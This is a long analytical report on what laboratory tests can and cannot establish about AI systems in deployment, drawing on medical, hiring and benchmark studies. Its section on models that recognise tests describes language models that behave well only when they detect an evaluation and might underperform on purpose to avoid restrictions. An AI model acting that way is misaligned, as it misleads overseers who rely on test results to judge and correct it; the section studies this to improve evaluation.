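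These are worst cases. The *Impossibility Theorems* paper acknowledges that adapting a classifier to a new population clearly works in practice, and the actual error rate could be 9 percent even when the upper limit is 64 percent. Experts could also provide the target data by judging past applications, so the warehouse company wouldn't have to use the tool first. But with enough of those judgements, the vendor could measure the error rate at the warehouse directly and would hardly need the formula.

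Selbst and colleagues object that this kind of theory represents a change of context only as a change in the statistics of the inputs and the correct answers. Their criticism is fair when the theory is used to predict harm, because even a perfect estimate of the target error rate, εₜ, would not account for human review or the severity of errors.

### Carrying over a causal effect

A buyer may care less about how often a tool errs than about what difference using it makes. That is a causal question, and Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when an experiment in one population can answer it for another. They noticed that writers on the subject mostly list threats, meaning things that could go wrong when a result is applied to a new population. Few state the assumptions that would justify applying it, because stating an assumption invites criticism. Researchers therefore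 prefer, as Pearl and Bareinboim put it, to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

Their first example is a randomised trial of a treatment in Los Angeles, with a separate result for each age group. New York has an older population. If people of the same age respond alike in the two cities, the effect in New York is

*E*(New York) = Σ *E*(Los Angeles, *z*) × *p*(New York, *z*),

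where *z* is an age group and *p* is its share of the New York population. The experiment provides the effects, and ordinary population statistics for New York provide the weights.

The same calculation would work for the scoring tool under a similar assumption. Suppose a trial finds that giving recruiters the tool raises wrongful rejections by 2 percentage points for experienced recruiters and by 8 points for new ones. If 75 percent of recruiters in the trial were experienced, the average effect was 3.5 points. At an employer where only 25 percent are experienced, the expected effect is 6.5 points. The trial's average would be wrong for that employer, but its separate results for experienced and new recruiters would still be useful.

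The formula fails if *z* is only a stand-in for what matters. In a second example, Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which has no effect of its own but is correlated with age. If New Yorkers simply learn languages younger and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result needs no adjustment, and reweighting it by language skill would introduce an error. We cannot tell from data on language skill alone whether the cities differ in age or in how early people learn languages. Similarly, "years with the company" might be a good guide to recruiting experience at one employer but a poor one at a bank that moves its staff between departments.

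A third difficulty arises when the treatment changes *z*. For example, a recruiter's attentiveness affects how many mistakes get through, and having the tool may make the recruiter less attentive. The weights then have to come from people in the new setting who already use the tool, at least in a pilot. Selbst and colleagues describe this problem in courts, where judges may treat scores differently once they see them every day.

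The general method is to draw a causal diagram and mark every place where the two populations might differ. The experimental result can be carried over to the new population if the rules of causal inference allow it to be rewritten so that each marked difference appears only in quantities observable there without an experiment. For an average causal effect, this condition is necessary and sufficient. If every part of the diagram is marked, the old experiment contributes nothing. To certify an effect, an assessor would therefore have to justify leaving some parts unmarked, which takes knowledge of how the employer works that no test of the tool can supply.

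### Fixing the context in advance

The simplest reply to the argument against certification is that the context of use can be known. Engineers routinely specify it for self-driving vehicles. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that traditional safety engineering assesses a system within its context of use, which for such a vehicle includes the road layout and speed limits. Assessors can then test the vehicle under those conditions, and its software can prevent it from driving outside them.

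This is a good reply when software or hardware can enforce the condition. The scoring tool's vendor could remove the automatic cut-off, so that no customer could use the tool as the warehouse company did. The vendor could also refuse applications in languages it had not tested. It could require recruiters to open an application before rejecting it, but could not make them read it. It could track the divergence *d* by monitoring whether new applications still look like the ones in its test, but it could not monitor whether they still deserve the same answers. A certificate can state the remaining conditions, and someone then has to check that they still hold.

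Another approach is to limit what the system can do. An engineer's blog post, *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, gives the example of an image classifier that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Nobody needs to worry about this system escaping human control, however capable the model is. Narrow outputs rule out some harms, but not discrimination. The warehouse company's software has only two outputs that matter, "reject" and "keep", and it wrongly rejects 800 people a year.

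### Guarantees for every context

A second reply is that some guarantees do not depend on context. Suppose that the probability of an uncorrected failure is at most *b* in every context and the severity is at most *m*. Since the probabilities of the contexts add up to one, the expected harm *H* is at most *b* × *m*, and the vendor would not need to know who its customers were to establish this limit.

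Guarantees of this form exist. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what a system releases, whatever else an observer knows. Certified robustness is a proof that changing an input by less than a stated amount will not alter the output. If a guarantee covered the harm itself, the argument against certification would fail for that harm. Usually, though, it covers only one way of causing the harm. A proof that small changes to a CV cannot alter its score does not prevent a former employee from logging in and reading the CV. Someone also has to justify *m*, which a mathematical proof about a program cannot do.

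### Passed and failed tests

Some people accept that a passed test certifies nothing but think a failed test is still informative. This is largely right for guarantees. If the scoring tool shows one applicant's address to another in a single laboratory test, that disproves a guarantee that it never does so, but a thousand tests without a leak would not prove the guarantee.

The contrast cannot be as sharp for forecasts, because if failing a test makes harm more likely, passing it must make harm less likely. Suppose that 20 percent of deployments of some kind of tool are harmful, and that a test fails 70 percent of the tools in the harmful deployments and 20 percent of the others. The probability of harm then rises from 20 to about 47 percent after a failure and falls to about 9 percent after a pass, so both results are useful to a buyer.

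A failed test disproves a guarantee that covers the tested conditions, but it predicts harm only where the deployment is similar enough to the test. A tool that fails on handwritten forms, for example, may be harmless at an employer that accepts only typed ones. The cause of a failure can also be unclear, since a wrong answer on the bias benchmark BBQ may indicate poor reasoning rather than bias.

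### Whether safety is a property of the model

Safety engineers had a version of this debate long before language models. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that safety emerges from a whole system, including its operators and managers. Engineers can test a valve to find out how reliable it is, but whether it is safe depends on the plant around it. An accident can happen even when every component works as specified. On this view, engineers who test a component more thoroughly learn more about it but may leave the main hazard unexamined.

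The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the idea to AI in 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may contain only a plausible request and a deadline. The linked page makes it malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to that page. A model that refused to write all such emails would also have to refuse many ordinary ones. A laboratory test of the model therefore cannot establish that nobody will misuse it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences should be elsewhere, for instance in email scanners.

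Their claim is narrower than the title, since it is primarily about misuse, and they expect it to apply "less strongly" to bias and accidents. They also allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as well, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model cannot verify whether the person consented. A developer can still make a model refuse all intimate images, and they think this is worth doing even though it blocks consensual ones too. They would also keep testing models, using red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as an early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do.

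Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argues that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its deployment, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. This is sensible advice about where to act, but it doesn't really contradict Narayanan and Kapoor on what a test can establish. Training a model to refuse certain requests may lower the probability of failure in thousands of contexts at once, but how much harm remains still depends on those contexts.

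A reader who commented on the essay on the site AI Snake Oil found it odd for companies to describe their models as being as intelligent as people and then add that the models cannot tell what a user is up to. Intelligence does not make up for missing information, and a human copywriter who saw only the text of the email might be fooled too. But an agent that builds the web page, writes the email and sends it has seen far more than the chatbots of 2024 did, so testing whether it refuses would give better evidence about phishing, although a careful criminal could still give each step to a different agent.

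## Accuracy, reliability and resilience outside the laboratory

A system's rate of wrong answers or crashes may change when it moves from a test set to a hospital or a customer's phone. Even so, accuracy, reliability and resilience should be the easiest properties to certify from a laboratory test, because a tester can count these failures without first deciding what is fair or what should be private. Much of the best evidence on such changes comes from medicine, where records show what later happened to the patients.

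### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

A benchmark score can be used to measure two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the particular questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the agency's February 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, the two can differ meaningfully, and evaluators often do not make clear which one they are reporting.

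Suppose a model answers 200 questions several times each, and always gets the same 160 right and the same 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80 percent, because running the benchmark again would change nothing. The best estimate of its generalised accuracy is also 80 percent, but a different 200 questions might have been harder. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 86 percent. A second model that scores 83 percent is certainly better on this benchmark but may be no better at such questions in general.

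Most models also vary from one run to the next. With *n* questions and *K* runs of each, the variance of the estimated generalised accuracy is

(*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*,

where *B* is the variance between questions and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same question. For benchmark accuracy, *B* drops out. More runs therefore reduce only the part of the uncertainty that comes from *W*, and a tester who wants to reduce the rest has to write more questions.

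NIST also tried a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates how difficult each question is and how able each model is. This method needs more assumptions than simple averaging but gave narrower confidence intervals when NIST applied it to 22 language models. It also separated variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. The models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid, but their results varied more between questions on the table problems and more between runs on the arguments. The difference would matter to someone using the job-application scoring tool, because submitting a CV again may help if the tool occasionally misreads any CV, but won't help if it always misreads that one.

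*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) requires test data to be independent of the model and sufficiently numerous. Even when the data meet both conditions, generalised accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark. A hospital needs to know a third quantity, the system's accuracy on the hospital's own cases when the hospital's staff use it.

### A test with no failures

A system can pass every trial in a test and still have a nonzero chance of failure. If it fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent. This limit is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

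After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1 percent, or 10,000 failures over 10 million uses. The true number could be zero, but lowering the limit to ten failures would require 3 million trials without a failure.

Fields with strict reliability targets need even more testing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To show by testing alone that they had met this target, engineers would need about 3 billion flight hours without such an error, or roughly 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying nonstop.

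The trials also have to be independent. If a tester runs 30 questions 100 times each without an error, there are 3,000 correct results but only 30 questions. The upper limit on the share of all such questions that the system gets wrong every time is still nearly 10 percent.

### Repeating and disturbing a task

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether AI agents give dependable results when someone repeats a task or changes its circumstances. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a benchmark of general assistant tasks and another of simulated customer service. Each agent attempted each task five times. They measured consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of successful attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds in four out of five attempts at every task has an accuracy of 80 percent but a consistency of only 0.36. An agent that always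 succeeds at 80 percent of the tasks and always fails the rest has the same accuracy and a consistency of 1.

Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency remained low for all the models, and that overall reliability improved only slightly over two years while accuracy rose a good deal. Many agents also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. However, most agents kept nearly all their accuracy when the researchers made tools time out or return errors with a probability of 20 percent, and they did about as well when the format of the data changed. This is good evidence of resilience, though the researchers note that they tried only some of the changes an agent will meet in practice.

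These results all come from laboratories, and they support laboratory testing. Five runs revealed the inconsistency before customers encountered it, whereas a single accuracy figure would have hidden it. Laboratory findings can also carry over from one model to another. Qi and colleagues applied the safeguards they had designed for one agent, unchanged, to 13 other systems, and all 13 improved on a set of 100 scenarios.

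Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent failing unpredictably at one task in ten may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, yet unacceptable if it acts alone.

### One model in many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Epic measured the model's accuracy by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites.

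In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results for 922,754 patients and found a similar AUROC of 0.65. But results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations, so the figure Epic reported was about right for some hospitals and badly wrong for others.

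The model's problems came partly from how Epic built and tested it. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. Epic also compared the model's scores with labels that were not based on clinical criteria for sepsis. A better laboratory test could have exposed both problems, so the episode does not show that laboratory testing was bound to fail.

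Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it over 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had adjusted the model before switching it on.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
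|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60 percent of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis, among those analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were accurate or, if anything, slightly low. The second version also did better than the first at every site. But a hospital could not have used another hospital's threshold, since 60 percent sensitivity required a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but sepsis was rarer there than in Oregon, so a smaller share of its flagged visits involved sepsis.

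The AUROC also depends on what the evaluator counts. In the table, each hospital visit is one case. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each score predicted sepsis within four hours, Michigan's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.75. None of these figures include the sepsis cases in the last row, which the researchers left out because the model cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count.

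Using a system can change the data used to evaluate it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, and Wong and colleagues used such orders to identify sepsis, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which makes a large effect less likely. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

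### What happens before the model sees an image

Google's eye-screening system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In a laboratory test on stored photographs from Thailand, it caught about 97 percent of the cases that needed a referral, compared with about 74 percent for human graders.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues then observed the system at 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). In the first six months, the system rejected 21 percent of 1,838 photographs for poor quality. Nurses often had no darkened room to take them in. Patients whose photographs were rejected might have to travel to a specialist at another hospital, even if the nurse saw nothing wrong. The clinics also had to upload the photographs, and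 during one screening session a two-hour internet outage cut the number of patients screened from 200 to 100.

The laboratory test used photographs that were already good enough to grade, and its figure might have been correct for the photographs the system accepted. But if disease were equally common among the rejected ones, and none of those patients saw a specialist, the system would catch only 77 percent of cases (0.97 × 0.79).

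In *Real-Time Diabetic Retinopathy Screening by Deep Learning in a Multisite National Screening Programme*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) reported on about 7,700 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The deep learning system caught about 91 percent of sight-threatening cases, while specialists who reviewed the photographs caught about 85 percent. The system could therefore perform well in ordinary clinics, but accuracy was only one of the things the clinics needed.

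### People using medical chatbots

A chatbot's performance depends even more on the people around it, because the user decides what to tell it and what to do with its answer. Andrew Bean led a randomised trial at the University of Oxford of how people use chatbots for medical advice. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers first gave the scenarios directly to three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They then asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong and what to do, either with one of the models or by their usual means, such as an internet search.

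Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) reports that the models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5 percent. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent of cases, and people using them did so in less than 44.2 percent. People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. Testing the models alone therefore predicted very poorly how often people using them would identify the condition. It better predicted how often they would choose the right course of action, though partly because the models themselves were not very good at that.

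Researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. Two participants described the symptoms of the same brain haemorrhage. The chatbot correctly sent the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to hospital, but told the other, who wrote of a "terrible" headache, to lie down in a dark room. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) also reports that people often didn't know what information the model needed and struggled to tell good advice from bad when the model gave both.

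*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) attributes the problem to benchmark questions that start from a case someone has already put into words. A patient may not know which symptoms are worth mentioning, and drawing them out is a large part of a doctor's work. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

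The models in the Oxford trial are now several generations old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The format of a test can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that five newer models averaged 63.6 percent accuracy on exam-style questions and 70.1 percent on messages written as a patient might write them. No patients took part, so this does not contradict the Oxford result, but it shows that more realistic wording does not always lower scores.

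Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, test more directly what a system's designers can do about the problem. In the Google Health app, 802 American adults discussed a health concern with one of two chatbots built on the same model. One had minimal instructions, while the other followed a set procedure, gathering background and preparing questions for the person's doctor. Both clinicians and participants rated the structured version higher. A test of the underlying model could not have predicted this difference, because both chatbots used the same one. The clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the participants', so a developer who collected only one kind could miss what the other would show. Tan and colleagues did not compare either chatbot with no chatbot, and they left effects on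 health to later studies.

This does not replicate the Oxford trial, which had a different task and a control group without AI. Reuters reported that the Oxford team planned a similar study in other countries and languages. A trial registry also lists *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a completed trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology that compared AI assistance with ordinary internet searches.

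### A benefit that held in practice

The best evidence for the other side comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

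| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They were the main outcome, and the researchers decided in advance that AI support would pass if the data ruled out a rate more than 20 percent higher than in the control group. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI support, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. AI support therefore passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

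No set of stored mammograms, however large, could have supplied this result. First, random assignment made the trial's two groups alike apart from chance, so the difference between them estimates what the AI support changed. An AUROC does not compare the software with what a clinic would otherwise have done. Second, radiologists made the decisions, so the result included any tendency to trust the software too much or to ignore it. Third, the researchers followed the women after screening and found cancers that nobody had seen at the time. If a test set takes its correct answers from what radiologists noticed, a cancer they missed is labelled as healthy tissue, and software that detects it is marked as raising a false alarm.

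The trial's results apply to a way of working in the Swedish programme, and a hospital elsewhere would still have to check whether its own practice is similar. In the United States, for instance, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so most of the reduction in reading work from letting the software choose between one reader and two would disappear. The women entered the trial in 2021 and 2022, but the results on interval cancers did not appear until 2026. A vendor that updates its software every few months could not run such a trial for each version, and would need laboratory tests to judge whether the new version is close enough to the one in the trial.

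### Models that recognise tests

All these comparisons assume that, given the same input, the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption is safe for a sepsis model, which calculates a score from a patient's record. It is less safe for recent language models, which can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly contained software, exposed in 2015, that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data include descriptions of tests and because test scenarios often look artificial. For example, a scenario might give the model a company inbox that contains only six emails, one of which reveals a convenient secret.

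In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked models to classify 1,000 transcripts drawn from both. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models have advanced a good deal since. Models of 2026 show signs of recognising tests, according to reports by outside evaluators and system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model and its tests. Some newer models show more of these signs than their predecessors. Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that a scenario looks staged.

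Recognising a test distorts its result only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 1 percent of the tasks it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 80 percent of tests and mistakes 5 percent of real tasks for tests, its failure rate will be 0.2 percent in testing and 0.95 percent in real use.

The rule of three also gives a weaker guarantee when a model can recognise tests. If the model recognises 90 percent of tests and never fails in those, only about 300 of 3,000 clean trials provide evidence about real use. The upper limit on the failure rate for tasks it treats as real rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, which would allow 100,000 failures in 10 million uses. If the model recognises every test, a clean record sets no limit, and running more tests of the same kind would not help, although it would if the only problem were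 a small sample.

The problem is probably worst for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent disobeys instructions or hides a mistake. A model that knows it is being tested will usually have no reason to answer arithmetic questions differently, though it could do badly on purpose if it had learned that a high score leads to restrictions.

Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Developers have also suppressed the internal activity that accompanies recognition and run the tests again. In some of these experiments bad behaviour increased, which suggests that part of the good behaviour depended on recognising the test. The suppression may also disturb other things in the model, so the new rate of bad behaviour may not match the rate in deployment.

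Another remedy is to build tests from records of real tasks, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. The most direct check is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour on similar tasks after release, but the results come too late for a buyer who wants a certificate before switching the system on.

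## Whether fairness tests can certify against discrimination

Suppose the vendor of the job-application scoring tool finds that 8 percent of qualified men and 14 percent of qualified women score below 50. These rates alone do not establish whether an employer who uses the tool will discriminate, because that also depends on the deployment, what the job requires and what "discriminate" means.

### Disparity, disparate impact and wrongful treatment

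A statistical disparity is a difference in how often something happens to members of different groups. Many disparities involve no wrongdoing. If a smaller share of one group's applicants hold a nursing licence, a hospital that hires only licensed nurses will reject a larger share of that group, but few people would call this discrimination.

American law recognises two forms of discrimination in hiring. In disparate treatment, an employer treats people differently because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. In disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral has substantially different results for different protected groups. Even if a practice has a disparate impact, the employer can defend it as job-related and necessary to the business. Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws. In *A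 Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the question about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A vendor cannot answer this by comparing men's scores with women's, because the answer also depends on the job.

Treatment can be morally wrong without any disparity between groups. A recruiter who throws away one application because of the name on it wrongs that applicant, even if the employer hires every group at the same rate. A test that compares group averages would not detect this wrong.

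NIST's framework sorts bias into three kinds by where it comes from. Systemic bias is present in data sets, in organisations' practices and in the wider society. Computational and statistical bias often stems from unrepresentative samples. Human-cognitive bias affects how people interpret a system's output or fill in missing information. NIST says all three can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. A test on stored applications is best at finding computational and statistical bias. It can reveal systemic bias only where it appears in the data, and it cannot reveal a recruiter's bias unless recruiters take part.

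### The four-fifths rule

The usual American measure of disparate impact in hiring is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below four fifths, or 0.8, is a sign of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a disparity that deserves investigation. Investigators also check whether chance could explain the difference. If groups *A* and *B* have *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants and selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂, the test statistic is

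*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)),

where *s* is the selection rate for the two groups together. If both groups really had the same chance of selection, *z* would be further from zero than 1.96 only about 5 percent of the time.

Suppose that 100 people from each group apply for each of two jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | Size of *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
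| Ward nurse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 | 2.9 |
| Order picker | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 | 2.9 |
| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and the difference in selection rates is statistically significant. But an auditor who pooled the two jobs would find equal selection rates. If each job's rates were unchanged but there were only 20 applicants from each group, *z* would be 1.3 for each job, and the auditor could not rule out chance.

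The ratio also depends on the cut-off. Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the average is 60 in one group and 55 in the other. At a cut-off of 50, 84 percent of the first group and 69 percent of the second pass, so the ratio is 0.82. At a cut-off of 65, 31 percent and 16 percent pass, so the ratio is 0.51. A vendor could truthfully certify that the tool satisfies the rule at 50, and an employer could then break the rule by raising the cut-off. The vendor could instead publish the ratio for every cut-off, which would take a few minutes.

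The difference between two groups can be large even when the ratio of their selection rates is above 0.8. If an employer selects 99 percent of one group and 80 percent of another, the ratio is 0.81, but the employer rejects members of the second group 20 times as often.

According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Without those parts, the Civil Rights Act would still prohibit disparate impact and anyone could still calculate the ratio, but employers would lose the EEOC's explanation of how to show that a selection test is job-related.

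### The pymetrics audit

The American company pymetrics screened job applicants with online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the client's successful employees from other players, and recommended applicants who played like those employees. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) likened an AI audit to the safety tests of a new car "before someone drives it".

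Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues at Northeastern University audited pymetrics in the summer of 2020 and published the results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). The company paid for the audit in full, through a grant to the university, before it saw the findings. Four of its employees co-authored the paper but did not alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors received the source code and the worksheets for seven finished models, but the data for only one of those models. The company had picked five of the seven at random.

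Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had reported their sex and race. The model had to reach an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every sex and racial group, whether the client accepted the top 50 percent of scores or the top 30 percent. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the code calculated the ratio correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as an input. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the data on a client's employees, and failed. A careless data scientist could have uploaded an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the company had passed.

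The auditors disclosed what they had left out. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. They did not study whether the games predict performance at work, and they did not audit the annual checks that pymetrics said it ran on models in use. They also could not establish whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a particular job, and warned that the fairness tests might be flawed if it did not. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) cites this audit as an example of the narrow scope that developers often set. The criticism is reasonable, but a narrow audit misleads people mainly when they assume it covered more than it did.

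### Four million real applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied what happened when people applied for real jobs, using records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Their agreement with pymetrics allowed the company to ask them to remove confidential information but not to veto the findings.

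| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 47 (5.32%) | 82 (10.62%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.74% | 25.87% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

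The pooled ratios all pass, as they had in the company's own earlier research. But when Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratio for each position, about one in ten positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions attracted many applications, including over a quarter of all those from Black applicants. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have received 11,513 more recommendations.

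The 10.62 percent is a share of the 772 positions with enough data, not of all 1,746. It is also cautious, because testing hundreds of positions produces some differences by chance, and Bommasani and colleagues applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms. Without the correction, 136 positions fail instead of 82. For Black women, one of the combinations that the 2020 audit had excluded, nearly 44 percent of applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women.

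The two studies can both be right. Wilson and colleagues checked that models had to pass the four-fifths rule on the bias group, while Bommasani and colleagues checked whether they passed it on the people who applied. A model can pass on the bias group and fail on a job's applicants if the applicants play the games differently. Part of the gap may also come from the cut-offs, since pymetrics tested its models at percentiles of the score and Bommasani and colleagues counted every score above 0.5 as a recommendation. The company's claim that its models satisfied the four-fifths rule correctly predicted the result for Black applicants in about nine in ten of the positions anyone could test, but it failed 82 times, so it was not a guarantee for real applicants. Pooling the data would have hidden all 82 failures, and the official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to have auditors merge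 data from several employers in this way.

Missing data limit what can be concluded from these numbers. The records lack the race of about 60 percent of applicants. The company had told its auditors that more than 75 percent of players filled in its demographic survey, but employers could choose not to include the survey. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the amount of adverse impact, because they could not count many affected applicants and had to leave out whole positions. But the ratios for individual positions could be too high or too low if people who report their race score differently from those who do not.

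The records also revealed a harm that no employer could find by testing only its own positions. Some people who applied for several jobs were recommended for none, which the researchers call systemic rejection. If every position independently rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, the average in the data, about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all four. The real figure was 10 percent. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected by all ten, though this is only about 20 people. Even after allowing for each position's own rejection rate, Bommasani and colleagues found more systemic rejection than chance would produce. One reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, and results that did not suit one model often did not suit the next. By contrast, when other researchers sent some 83,000 invented applications to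 108 large American firms, the pattern of rejections was what independent decisions would produce.

Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models to find out whether every model would reject some of the same people. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people would have to apply to about 25 positions rather than 10 to bring the risk of systemic rejection, meaning rejection from every position they applied to, below 0.1 percent.

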